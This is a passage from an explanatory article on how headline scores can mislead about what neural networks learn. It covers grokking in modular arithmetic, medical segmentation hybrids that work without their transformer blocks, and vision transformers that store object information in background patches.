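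So for thousands of passes the held-out score understated what the network had learned. The general method was already there, but the memorised one was still interfering with it. The two measures can't be calculated without knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. They also took a lot of manual work and apply only to this task, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge.

The score also doesn't show when a network's internals have stopped changing. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions the number vectors span. In one network without attention, the effective rank was about 48 when the network started solving held-out problems and about 12 after much more training. This compression generally lagged the jump in accuracy by at least 10,000 steps. A similar network that generalised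 only partially had an effective rank of about 46 at the same stage, and its effective rank never fell much, so a single early measurement would have made the two look alike.

The effect was smaller in transformers, with early values typically 1.3 to 1.5 times the final ones. The lag also depended on the architecture. Without layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations, 87% of the compression was complete when accuracy jumped. Adding it cut that share to 25%. Truong also cites work by Prakash and Martin in which very long training made held-out accuracy fall back to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect.

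### Clocks, pizzas and logarithms

Even a perfect held-out score does not show which algorithm a network has learned. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-block transformer to add modulo 59. The standard kind used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other kind had constant attention weights, so it had no easy way to multiply sines and cosines together. It appeared to use a different method, the Pizza.

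The Pizza method takes the point halfway between two numbers on the circle. In the example above, 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288, so the halfway point lies in the direction of 252 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 504 degrees, which is again the position of 2. The method is weaker when the two numbers are further apart, because their halfway point is closer to the centre of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs therefore have the same halfway point, the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10.

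In the Pizza method, the output score of the right answer also depends on |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, the distance of the halfway point from the centre. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, this network got 32.8% of problems right and failed completely at certain values of a−b. With three circles, each weak at different values of a−b, it got 91.4% right. The standard network got 100% right with three circles.

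Others dispute that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied groups of neurons together instead of one at a time, across hundreds of trained circuits. They conclude that both kinds of transformer implement the same algorithm with geometrically equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise argues for one abstract algorithm behind the different circuits. Researchers had to examine the networks' internals to have this debate, which seems to be partly about how much detail two networks must share before they count as doing the same thing.

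An unfamiliar algorithm can also look messy. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks that learn modular multiplication do addition on a circle, as networks that learn modular addition do. They multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 2: 2 is 2¹, 4 is 2², 3 is 2³ and 1 is 2⁴. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add the exponents 1 and 2 to get 3, and 2³ is 8, which is 3 modulo 5. The networks seemed to use nearly every frequency when the numbers were arranged by size, but only a few frequencies remained when the researchers arranged them by exponent.

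Division should work the same way, with exponents subtracted, although Sheppard and colleagues did not extract an algorithm from their division network. The result is a reason for caution about judging a representation by eye, as people have mostly done with the skull networks, because irregular neuron pictures may mean either that the network is disorganised or that the observer has put the inputs in the wrong order.

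### Rewarding a network for regular activations

If good organisation helps learning, training for it directly should make a network generalise sooner. Sheppard and colleagues tried this with what they call a unified factored organiser. It is an autoencoder, a small network that squeezes its input through a narrow bottleneck and then tries to reconstruct it. The input here consists of activations from the main network. Regular activations are easy to reconstruct and irregular ones are not, so the reconstruction error can act as a penalty:

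total loss = task error + λ × reconstruction error

The number λ sets the weight given to regularity. It starts at zero so that the main network can begin to fit its data. Sheppard and colleagues rescale the activations before compressing them, because otherwise the main network could reduce the penalty just by shrinking all its activations.

The two networks train in turn. An organiser that learned to reconstruct everything would stop penalising irregular activations. The organiser therefore trains only on the examples it already reconstructs best, eventually just 10% of all examples in the arithmetic experiments, and the main network has to adapt on the rest.

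Sheppard and colleagues first tried this on the evolved butterfly picture. With an organiser, gradient descent produced networks in which more of the neuron pictures were symmetric and more resembled a butterfly. Kumar and colleagues had doubted that ordinary training could do this. But the results varied with the random starting weights, and some badly tuned runs failed to draw the butterfly properly. Even the successful networks drew its small body slightly less accurately than a network trained without an organiser. The judgement that their internals were better was also made only by eye.

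The researchers trained each version on division modulo 97 with eight different random seeds and recorded when each run first got 99% of the held-out problems right. The organiser could compress either neuron activations or attention weights. It could process either the values of one neuron or attention weight across many problems, or those of a whole block on a single problem.

| What the organiser compresses | Median steps, with weight decay | Runs that generalised | Median steps, no weight decay | Runs that generalised |
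|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 98,000 | 8 of 8 | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| One attention weight, many problems | 8,000 | 8 of 8 | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| One neuron, many problems | 48,000 | 7 of 8 | undefined | 1 of 8 |
| A block's attention weights, one problem | 13,000 | 8 of 8 | 16,000 | 8 of 8 |
| A block's neurons, one problem | 31,000 | 8 of 8 | 66,000 | 8 of 8 |

The best version needed about 12 times fewer steps to generalise than weight decay alone. When neither it nor the baseline used weight decay, it needed 114 times fewer steps than the baseline, but two of its eight runs had still not generalised after 4 million steps. Compressing a block's attention weights was a little slower, at 78 times fewer steps than the baseline, but every run generalised.

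These effects are large, but they are measured in training steps, not computing time, and each step takes more computation because the organiser has to run and train as well. The multiples also depend on the baseline. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the organisers by trial and error, but chose a weight decay of 0.03 partly because it made the plain network generalise reliably at around 100,000 steps. The method is also far from working on a language model. The versions that follow one neuron or attention weight need a slot for every possible input, which is feasible for 9,312 problems but not for English. All versions assume fixed-length sequences in which each position always has the same role.

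The speed-up only partly shows that organisation helps. Weight decay alone cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 98,000, about 13 times fewer, by shrinking weights. Other researchers have sped up generalisation by amplifying the slowly changing part of the training signal or by confining activations to a sphere, so rewarding regularity isn't the only way to do it. Sheppard and colleagues also tested organisers that kept their random starting weights and never trained. When these compressed a whole block at a time, the network still generalised two to three times faster, so some of the benefit probably comes from the bottleneck alone. But in every setting with weight decay, organisers that trained selectively beat both the untrained ones and those that trained on everything, which is the best evidence that a learned model of regularity adds something.

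*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) provides a more direct test by changing which regularity a one-block transformer is rewarded for as it learns modular addition. The researchers rewarded it for representing problems with the same sum alike in one condition. In another, they grouped problems by the difference a − b, which is just as regular but wrong for the task, and in a third they grouped them at random. They conclude that task-specific structure controls the grokking delay. An organiser has no information about the right answer, so it would also reward a simple but wrong pattern, and only the task error can rule that pattern out.

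### Withheld combinations of rules

Held-out problems in modular arithmetic use new pairs of numbers but always the same operation. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, ran a harder test of whether a small transformer can combine two familiar operations that never appeared together in its training. The task uses seven operations on six-digit binary numbers (0 to 63) rather than modular arithmetic. XOR, for example, writes a 1 wherever exactly one of two numbers has a 1, and OR writes a 1 wherever at least one of them does.

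Suppose the hidden operations are XOR followed by OR. Applying XOR to 9 (001001) and 3 (000011) gives 10 (001010), and applying OR to that and 6 (000110) gives 14 (001110). The network receives 9, 3, 6 and 14, plus a new number such as 5. It has to name the two operations, give the intermediate result 10, and apply the second operation to 10 and 5, which gives 15. Seven operations make 49 ordered pairs. For each pair, Gray trained networks on the other 48 and tested them on that pair, using three random seeds.

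Accuracy on the pairs seen in training was between 88% and 94%, whichever pair was withheld. Accuracy on the withheld pair averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. Of the four pairs that Gray studied closely, XOR followed by OR was the easiest, at 73.2%, and a right shift (which moves every digit one place to the right and drops the last) followed by XOR was the hardest, at 28.2%. Accuracy also varied with the random seed. For one pair, three networks with the same design scored 37.0%, 47.6% and 78.6%.

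There is a fair case for optimism, because the networks did well where simpler methods failed. Two of those methods, one based on the most similar training examples, scored 0% on the withheld pairs, and the best simple baseline averaged 4.3%. Gray also changed some of the inputs to fit a different second operation. The network's output usually changed to the new second operation while its answer for the first stayed the same, so it must treat the two operations as at least partly separate. In Gray's main experiment, on a grid of cells that update by XOR, transformers often recovered a missing entry of the rule even though similarity to the training examples provably pointed to the wrong answer.

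But the networks learned less than the training data allowed. Gray wrote a program that built a table for each operation from the training examples and tried every pair of operations. The program scored at least 99% on the seven withheld pairs for which Gray gives detailed results. The networks could do well on the seen pairs without extracting all the information in the examples. Gray suggests that operations that discard information, such as the right shift, make it easier to rely on an approximation that fits only the seen pairs.

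In the network trained without XOR followed by OR, Gray switched off a single attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within the attention part. Accuracy on the withheld pair fell from 69% to 47%, but accuracy on the pairs used in training fell by only 1.7 percentage points. Testing only the training pairs would have made the head look nearly redundant.

A score is therefore most informative when a network can't achieve it without the structure being tested for. Training accuracy is weak evidence because a network can achieve it by memorising. This also helps explain how the trained skull network could have perfect output but disorganised representations. Kumar and colleagues trained it on every pixel, so there was nothing left to generalise to. The arithmetic networks hadn't seen half of the division table, so a high score on that half is good evidence that they found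 a general rule. To test whether a network can recombine what it has learned, researchers have to withhold whole combinations from training. That is easy with 49 pairs of operations, but when a language model has been trained on much of the internet, it is hard to be sure that any combination is new.

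## Medical image networks that work as well without their transformer blocks

The arithmetic networks consisted almost entirely of transformer blocks, so the blocks had to do most of the computation. Many networks for medical images also contain other components, which could produce a good score by themselves. In *Primus*, Wald, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained nine widely cited networks for outlining organs and tumours, each with and without its transformer blocks. Six did almost as well without them.

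### Outlining organs and tumours

These networks perform segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image or every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) of a scan. In an abdominal CT scan, for example, a network might label each voxel as kidney, tumour or neither. Doctors can use the labelled regions to plan radiotherapy or check whether a tumour has grown.

The usual benchmark score is the Dice score, which measures how well the network's outline overlaps with an expert's. If A is the set of voxels that the network labels as tumour and B is the set that the expert does, then

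Dice = 2 × (voxels in both A and B) / (voxels in A + voxels in B)

Suppose the network marks 100 voxels and the expert marks 80, with 72 voxels in common. The Dice score is (2 × 72) / (100 + 80), or 80%. A perfect match scores 100%.

The standard network for this task is the U-Net, a convolutional network. It applies the same small filters at every position, so each step combines information only from a small neighbourhood. The first half, the encoder, shrinks the image in stages to pick out larger and larger features. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the result back to full size, and skip connections carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. nnU-Net, released in 2018, sets up a U-Net automatically for each new dataset.

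Researchers began adding transformer blocks because attention can relate distant parts of a scan directly. The survey *Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2022) describes nnFormer as a network in which convolution encodes precise spatial information and the transformer layers encode global context. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025) gives a similar reason for the transformer blocks in two other networks, UNETR and SwinUNETR.

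The networks differ in where they use transformers. TransUNet has its transformer blocks in the middle of a U-Net, where the image is smallest. TransFuse runs a transformer and a convolutional network side by side and merges their features. UNETR has a transformer encoder and a convolutional decoder. By September 2025, the nine networks that Wald and colleagues tested together had almost 25,000 citations.

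### The UNet index

To measure how much of each network lies outside its transformer blocks, Wald and colleagues defined the UNet index:

UNet index = (all parameters − parameters in transformer blocks) / parameters of a standard nnU-Net

A standard nnU-Net has about 30 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. SwinUNETR has 62.2 million, but only 7.9% are in its transformer blocks. The remaining 57.3 million are nearly twice as many as in a whole nnU-Net, which gives SwinUNETR a UNet index of 57.3/30 = 1.91. CoTr has an index of 1.08, and the other seven networks range from 0.12 to 0.70.

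Wald and colleagues then trained all nine networks and an nnU-Net under similar conditions on two sets of CT scans. The nnU-Net outlined kidneys and their tumours better than all nine, and outlined abdominal organs better than all of them except CoTr.

Isensee, Wald and colleagues had already found much the same on six datasets in *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024). On kidney tumours, for instance, the original nnU-Net scored 86.0%, SwinUNETR 81.3% and nnFormer 75.9%, although nnFormer beat nnU-Net on heart scans. They blame earlier claims that newer networks beat the U-Net on unfair comparisons, in which the new network had extra training data or more computing power, or the U-Net was badly configured. Such claims also rested on a median of only three datasets. One popular dataset has just 30 scans, and the random variation in its results was larger than the differences between methods.

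Both papers come from the group that develops nnU-Net, whose training framework might favour convolutional networks. Isensee and colleagues reply that a convolutional network also did best among the three networks they tested in a rival framework.

### Training without the transformer blocks

For the removal test, Wald and colleagues replaced every transformer block with an identity function, which passes on its input unchanged. They then trained each altered network from scratch, with three random seeds, and compared it with the original.

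If they had removed the blocks from a trained network and its score had not dropped, that network would not have needed them. But they retrained the network without the blocks, so a steady score shows only that the rest of the network could have learned the task alone. The original network could still divide the task among its blocks, like toy model A, even if training without some of them produces a network like model C.

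Without their transformer blocks, six of the nine networks lost less than 3% on both datasets. TransFuse, TransBTS, TransUNet and CoTr improved on at least one dataset. Wald and colleagues suggest that the transformer blocks may sometimes hinder learning.

In *Transformer Utilization in Medical Image Segmentation Networks*, Roy, Koehler and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier version of this test on eight of the nine networks, replacing the transformer blocks with simple linear operations. The table shows the networks' Dice scores on a dataset of 300 kidney scans, next to the UNet index from Wald and colleagues.

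| Network | UNet index | Dice with transformer blocks | Dice without |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinUNETR | 1.91 | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| CoTr | 1.08 | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| TransUNet | 0.70 | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| nnFormer | 0.47 | 79.8% | 84.2% |
| TransFuse | 0.41 | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| TransBTS | 0.35 | 83.1% | 86.0% |
| UNETR | 0.26 | 82.0% | 74.7% |
| UTNet | 0.25 | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Only UNETR lost more than one point. None of the networks, with or without transformer blocks, reached the 89.3% that nnU-Net scored.

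Wald and colleagues argue that a high UNet index goes with less use of the transformer blocks. The table supports this only loosely, because UNETR and UTNet have almost the same index but only UNETR needed its blocks. This is probably because UTNet has ordinary convolutional blocks throughout, so it is still a small U-Net without its transformer blocks, while UNETR loses its encoder. The index counts the parameters outside the transformer blocks but does not show whether they form a network that can do the task.

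The two papers' results for nnFormer conflict. Its score rose by 4.4 points in the earlier test when its transformer blocks were replaced, but Wald and colleagues list it among the three networks that gained most from their transformer blocks. The tests used different datasets, different replacements for the blocks and different optimizers to train nnFormer. Its score in the earlier test also varied a lot between splits of the data. So it isn't clear how much nnFormer needs its transformer blocks.

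*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025), from outside the group, provides some support. It tested a hybrid network that outlines foot ulcers in two-dimensional images, using five random seeds. Removing the transformer blocks had a small, statistically insignificant effect on the Dice score. The only significant drop, 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, came from simplifying the error measure used in training. The case for keeping the blocks therefore rests on interpretability and on how well the network performs on images from other sources. The second reason is fair, because a Dice score on familiar data can't rule out that the blocks make a network more robust.

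The same problem occurs in networks that don't use transformers. U-Mamba is a segmentation network with Mamba layers, which also process long sequences. Isensee and colleagues trained the version with Mamba layers only in the middle of the network, then trained it again with those layers switched off. The two scored within 0.25 points of each other on all six datasets. The reported improvement had come from the U-Net around the Mamba layers, which was better than the U-Net used in the original comparison.

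In the tests by Wald and colleagues, UNETR, nnFormer and SwinUNet gained the most from their transformer blocks but were among the worst-performing networks. SwinUNet scored lowest overall, and UNETR scored lowest among the networks that process whole volumes instead of flat slices. No network that depended on its transformer blocks matched nnU-Net.

### Internal similarity and more data

A network could score the same without its transformer blocks and still work differently. Wald and colleagues therefore used CKA to compare representations in the original networks with those in versions trained without transformer blocks. Networks trained from different random seeds never match exactly, so the researchers also compared the original networks with one another. In six of the nine designs, the representations just before the output were about as similar between an original and a version without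 transformer blocks as between two originals trained from different seeds.

UNETR is one of the six networks with similar representations, although it clearly does worse without its transformer blocks. CKA can therefore miss differences that affect the Dice score, so the similar representations in the other five are weaker evidence than they seem.

Comparing the two versions at the transformer blocks reveals more about the original networks. An identity function can't change a representation, so if the original blocks make large changes, the two versions should become less similar between the start and end of those blocks. In TransBTS, UTNet and TransFuse, similarity hardly fell. This suggests that the transformer blocks in these three networks changed the representations very little, which the removal test alone can't show. CKA could still have missed a small but useful update, since it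 mostly reflects the largest differences between inputs.

The best defence of the transformer blocks is that they were trained on too little data. Transformers are hard to train on small datasets, and most medical datasets have tens or hundreds of labelled scans, while the common version of ImageNet has 1.3 million pictures. Wald and colleagues trained each network on subsets ranging from 1% to 100% of 1,000 CT scans and tested it on 251 others. If too little data were the problem, the transformer blocks should help more as the number of training scans grows.

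With more scans, the gap between the versions with and without transformer blocks widened in four networks. Only UNETR, SwinUNETR and SwinUNet clearly benefited, because the fourth, TransFuse, did worse with its transformer blocks than without them. The result for the other five is ambiguous, because scores get harder to improve near their ceiling, which can keep a gap from growing. A thousand scans is also very few for a transformer. The experiment shows that several hundred more scans won't make the transformer blocks useful in most of these networks, but it doesn't show what effect millions would have.

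### A network that needs its transformer

Wald and colleagues also designed a network, called Primus like their paper, that consists almost entirely of transformer blocks. The largest version has 326 million parameters, about 99% of them in those blocks. One simple layer turns the scan into tokens, and a small decoder turns the tokens back into a full-size outline.

Two changes made this work. UNETR's tokens are cubes of 16 × 16 × 16 voxels, which can blur small details, so Primus uses 8 × 8 × 8 cubes. This produces eight times as many tokens, and attention takes 64 times as much computation. Primus also encodes positions by rotating the vectors that attention compares. The angles depend on each token's position, so the comparison depends on the distance and direction between two tokens. In tests on four datasets, smaller tokens raised the average Dice score from 77.0% to 79.4%, and the rotations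 raised it to 87.7%.

On nine datasets, the best Primus versions averaged 78.8%, compared with 70.7% for UNETR, 79.3% for CoTr, 80.7% for the standard nnU-Net and 81.5% for ResEnc-L, a larger and newer nnU-Net. At least one version of Primus beat the standard nnU-Net on four of the nine datasets. So a network that relies on its transformer blocks can come close to a U-Net's accuracy, but relying on them brought no overall gain.

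Primus did worst on brain metastases, small tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body. The mid-sized version scored 55.5%, compared with 66.5% for nnU-Net. With voxels one millimetre wide, a token covers about 0.5 cubic centimetres, roughly ten times the volume of a typical metastasis in that dataset. When Wald and colleagues shrank each token to 4 × 4 × 4 voxels, Primus slightly outperformed the standard nnU-Net on the split of the data they tested. To keep the number of tokens manageable, they had to give the network a smaller part of the scan at a time, which lowered its score on abdominal organs.

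Wald and colleagues (2026) later added PrimusV2, which uses convolutional layers to make the tokens. It outperforms the standard nnU-Net across the nine datasets and is on a par with ResEnc-L. They ran the removal test on both of their networks. Primus lost about 68 Dice points without its transformer, and PrimusV2 lost about 5. They conclude that PrimusV2 is much more of a hybrid than Primus, but that its transformer still contributes.

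Primus was bound to fail without its transformer blocks, because no other component combines information from different tokens. Without them, it has to label each small cube of the scan separately. The loss of 68 points therefore confirms that Primus uses its transformer, but not that the transformer's representations are robust or well organised. Wald and colleagues also removed all the blocks together, so one or more of them could still be redundant.

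The results from the hybrids don't apply to pure transformers such as GPT-3. In a hybrid, the convolutional layers can learn the task without the transformer blocks. A language model without its blocks would have only its embedding and unembedding, which can't relate one word to another. The hybrid results do show that people can credit a good score to the wrong component, even in networks with thousands of citations.

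Wald and colleagues expect that Primus could overtake convolutional networks if it first learned from large numbers of unlabelled scans. This hasn't happened so far. In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the original Primus with ResEnc-L after both had trained on about 114,000 unlabelled head-and-neck images. Across five training methods and 14 tasks, ResEnc-L ranked higher in 57 of the 70 comparisons. Primus did best at segmentation when it was first trained to fill in missing parts of a scan. The study did not test PrimusV2, however.

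A Primus network can have the better Dice score and still do much worse at detecting small lesions. Islam and Tabassum (2026), in *Brain Metastases Segmentation for BraTS 2026 Task 1*, trained a Primus network and ResEnc-L on the same scans. Primus scored slightly higher for the part of a tumour that lights up with contrast dye, with a Dice score of 71.0% against 69.3%. But its F1 for small lesions, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed lesions and false alarms, was 0.052, against 0.452 for ResEnc-L. Islam and Tabassum attribute this to Primus's coarse tokens. They did not test smaller tokens, but their explanation fits the improvement that Wald and colleagues got from using them. If it is correct, some of the information needed to find a small tumour is lost before the first transformer block.

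## Image classifiers that store the object in background patches

The medical hybrids contained convolutional layers that could learn the task without the transformer blocks. A standard vision transformer has no such layers, so its blocks must learn the task. But its classification score depends directly on only one of the vectors that the last block produces, and the others can represent the wrong part of the picture. In a photograph of a dog, for instance, the vector for a patch of sky may carry information about the dog.

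### Patches and the CLS token

A vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels cuts a standard picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Most designs add one more token, CLS (short for "class"), which does not correspond to any part of the picture. It starts as the same learned vector for every picture and collects information from the patches through attention in each block. After the last block, the classifier uses only CLS.

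The patch vectors affect the classification only through what attention passes on from them. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues note in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) that most training methods calculate the error from CLS alone. Such training does not require the vector for a patch showing a dog's ear to describe an ear.

People also use these networks for tasks that need a description of each place in the picture, such as segmentation or estimating how far away each point is. Researchers usually test the networks on these tasks by training a probe on the patch vectors. The standard segmentation score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, it divides the area shared by the prediction and the correct outline by the total area they cover together, then averages the results over the categories. In the earlier tumour example, the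 network marked 100 voxels, the expert marked 80 and they agreed on 72, so the intersection over union is 72 / (100 + 80 − 72), or 67%, compared with a Dice score of 80%.

### Outlier patches and registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examines DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabeled images. In the largest version, about 2% of the patches had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers appeared only after a third of training. They emerged around block 15 of 40, mostly in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds.

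Probes showed that the outliers had lost much of their local information. A probe correctly predicted an ordinary patch's position in the grid 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8%. But the outliers held more information about the whole picture. A classifier given a single patch vector recognised the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time if the patch was an outlier and 17.1% if it was ordinary.

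Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses patches with little useful content to store information about the whole picture. They therefore added registers, which are extra tokens with no image content that the network can use for storage and then discards at the end. When they trained networks with registers, the outliers disappeared. The ImageNet accuracy of one DINOv2 network rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its segmentation score on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes, rose from 46.6 to 47.9 mIoU.

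### The patch score and Point-in-Box

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that the outliers are only a symptom. Their patch score measures how closely each patch resembles the network's summary of the picture, using the cosine between the patch's vector and CLS. If the network keeps information about the dog where the dog is, the patches on the dog should get the highest scores. Convolutional networks have no CLS, so for those they use the average over all positions instead.

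Point-in-Box is the percentage of pictures in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box people drew around the object. Shi and colleagues calculated it on ImageNet pictures with a single marked object. A vision transformer trained on labels scored 42.7, while a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, scored 68.4. Long vectors can't be the whole cause of the transformer's low score. Registers removed its outliers, but its score fell slightly, to 41.5. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, has no outliers and still scored only 45.3, against 71.1 for a ResNet trained in the same way.

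A score of 42.7 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the boxes are. If boxes covered 40% of the picture on average, a patch picked at random would land in the box 40% of the time, and 42.7 would be barely better than chance. However, Shi and colleagues also plotted the scores of all patches, and most of the highest-scoring ones were background patches.

They then blanked out patches in the input picture, starting with the highest-scoring, and classified it again. Accuracy did not fall even with 70% of the patches blanked out, and in one case it rose by 1.2%. Blanking out the lowest-scoring patches instead reduced accuracy by up to 60%.

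This test shows that the classifier gets its evidence from the object. A network that recognised cows by the grass around them should have done worse once the grass was gone. The background patches resemble CLS because the blocks have copied information about the object into them. Shi and colleagues call this a shortcut, but unlike the pneumonia detector's use of a metal token, or the shortcuts that researchers plant in training pictures, it doesn't make the answer depend on irrelevant pixels. The test can't show whether the network needs to store information in the background patches, because a blanked-out patch still has a vector that later blocks can write to.

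Shi and colleagues also followed a vision transformer and a ResNet through training. The vision transformer's accuracy rose steadily, but its Point-in-Box barely moved, from about 0.42 to 0.44, and stayed below the ResNet's throughout. The pattern is therefore present long before outliers would appear, and accuracy alone would not reveal it.

### Lazy aggregation

Shi and colleagues call their explanation lazy aggregation. A label such as "dog" applies to the whole picture, so the training error does not depend on where the network stores information about the dog. Background patches usually outnumber object patches, and attention lets every patch take in information from every other. Shi and colleagues argue that the easiest way to reduce the error early in training is to spread information about the object across the background, where the CLS token can collect it.

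To test the role of the labels, they enlarged the patches from 16 × 16 to 28 × 28 pixels, which lowered the share of background patches by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. This is weak evidence, because the labels still applied to whole pictures. The change also cut the number of patches from 196 to 64 and made each one three times as large, which might affect Point-in-Box by itself.

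To test the role of attention, they restricted it to small windows of neighbouring patches in a smaller network.

| Where attention was restricted | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 72.3% | 50.1 |
| Four blocks | 71.7% | 52.1 |
| All blocks | 63.9% | 59.8 |

This is better evidence, since Point-in-Box rises as the restriction spreads. But the unrestricted small network scored 50.1, compared with 42.7 for the larger one, so something else, such as network size or training settings, must affect the score nearly as much as the windows do. The 8.4-point loss of accuracy means that long-range attention is useful, so removing it is not a good remedy.

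### A summary made from selected patches

The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose, LaSt-ViT, changes how the network forms its summary. For each entry in the vector, it picks the K patches with the most stable values and averages only those. To measure stability, it smooths each patch vector along its entries, removing rapid changes, and compares the result with the original:

stability = smoothed value / (|smoothed value − original value| + ε)

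The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Smoothing should change patches on an object less than background patches, because the object patches have a more uniform meaning. This is an assumption about natural pictures, but in the examples that Shi and colleagues show, the most frequently selected patches lie on the object.

With this change, Point-in-Box rose from 42.7 to 55.1 for the network trained on labels and from 44.5 to 69.7 for DINO. Part of the gain follows from the method, since an average of patches will resemble the patches it was computed from. Segmentation is a more independent test. The table shows segmentation results for OpenCLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. It can outline objects without further training by comparing each patch vector with the vectors for words such as "dog".

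| How the network forms its summary | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over all patches | 55.8% | 10.7 |
| Largest value of each entry | 53.1% | 71.9 |
| Most stable patch (K = 1) | 53.5% | 72.7 |
| 49 most stable patches | 55.8% | 75.8 |
| 98 most stable patches | 56.2% | 75.9 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3% | 13.5 |

Two of these networks have the same accuracy, 55.8%, but one scores 10.7 at segmentation and the other 75.8, so accuracy is almost useless here as a guide to the quality of the patch vectors. The table also suggests that smoothing matters less than choosing some patches over others, because taking the largest value of each entry brings most of the gain. Doing so lowers accuracy by 2.7 points, a loss the stability method avoids.

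The same thing happened in a network trained on labels. Using the seven most stable patches instead of a plain average over all patches raised its accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.8%, but more than doubled its score for locating objects, from 15.3 to 32.1.

### Patch vectors that get worse with training

Lazy aggregation explains what happens when training gives the patches no target of their own. Some self-supervised methods give patches a target, and their patch vectors can still deteriorate. In DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3, a student network is given one version of a picture and trained to match the output of a teacher network that is given another. The teacher is a slowly updated average of the student. One part of the training error compares their CLS outputs. Another compares the student's predictions for patches hidden from it with the teacher's outputs for the same patches.

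*DINOv3* (2025) reports that the ImageNet accuracy of Meta's largest DINOv3 network, which has 6.7 billion parameters, kept rising throughout training, but its segmentation score began to fall after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early levels. At 200,000 steps, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a smooth region around it. By 600,000 steps, many irrelevant patches had become similar to it too. The patches were gradually becoming more similar to CLS. These were not the outliers that Darcet and colleagues had described, because the network had registers and the lengths of its patch vectors stayed stable.

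The developers' remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the network as a reference. It takes its name from the Gram matrix, a table of the similarities between every pair of patches in a picture. If X holds the patch vectors of the current network, one per row and scaled to length 1, and Y holds those of the earlier version, the penalty is

‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖²

Suppose the earlier version gave a dog's ear and a patch of sky a similarity of 0.1, and the current one gives them 0.6. That pair adds (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25 to the penalty twice, because the table lists each pair in both orders. The vectors can change without adding to the penalty as long as the similarities stay the same.

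The developers introduced the penalty after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. On ADE20K, the score rose from 50.3 to 53.6 mIoU, or to 55.7 when the earlier version processed the images at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%, so the network with the damaged patch vectors was slightly better at classification.

Gram anchoring preserves only the similarities between patches within a picture. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tests a version that uses a DINO network as the reference. In a mid-sized network, the anchoring greatly improved matching points between views but had mixed effects on how well a probe could recover a patch's own appearance. In a larger network, it made appearance easier to recover in the late blocks but didn't consistently improve matching.

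*Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the decline in all sixteen self-supervised methods it tested. DINO lost 4.0 mIoU from its best point even when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, so unfamiliar test pictures were not the reason. In some methods, patches of different categories became harder to separate, and in others the vectors used fewer independent directions. Using a measure that needs no labels to choose an earlier saved version of each network improved segmentation by 3.0 mIoU on average.

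### Which blocks are responsible

In *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, Su (2026) calculated Point-in-Box after different blocks of a small DINO network, at different stages of training over 200 passes through ImageNet. The early blocks had consistently high scores, and the scores fell progressively in the later ones. But the early blocks were much worse for segmentation than the later ones, so Point-in-Box does not measure the quality of patch vectors. Su infers that a patch vector must contain something about what the object is, as well as keep information in the right place.

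Segmentation did get worse again in the last few blocks. Su recovered most of this loss by giving the segmentation probe the CLS vector alongside each patch vector. The network therefore still had much of the missing information, but not in the patch vectors.

Su's remedy is to make attention more selective by replacing the usual softmax function with one called entmax-1.5. Softmax gives every patch at least a little weight. For three patches with scores of 3, 2 and 0, the weights are about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Entmax-1.5 gives the same patches about 83%, 17% and exactly zero. Every patch can still draw on any other, but weak connections get zero weight.

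| Version of the network | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation on Pascal VOC (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.5% | 42.8 |
| Four registers | 70.0% | 44.3 |
| Separate processing of CLS and patches | 70.0% | 46.2 |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.1% | 48.8 |

The gains were smaller on two other segmentation datasets (2.1 and 1.1 mIoU), and depth estimates hardly changed. Su tested only one small network and did not check how much the results vary between random seeds.

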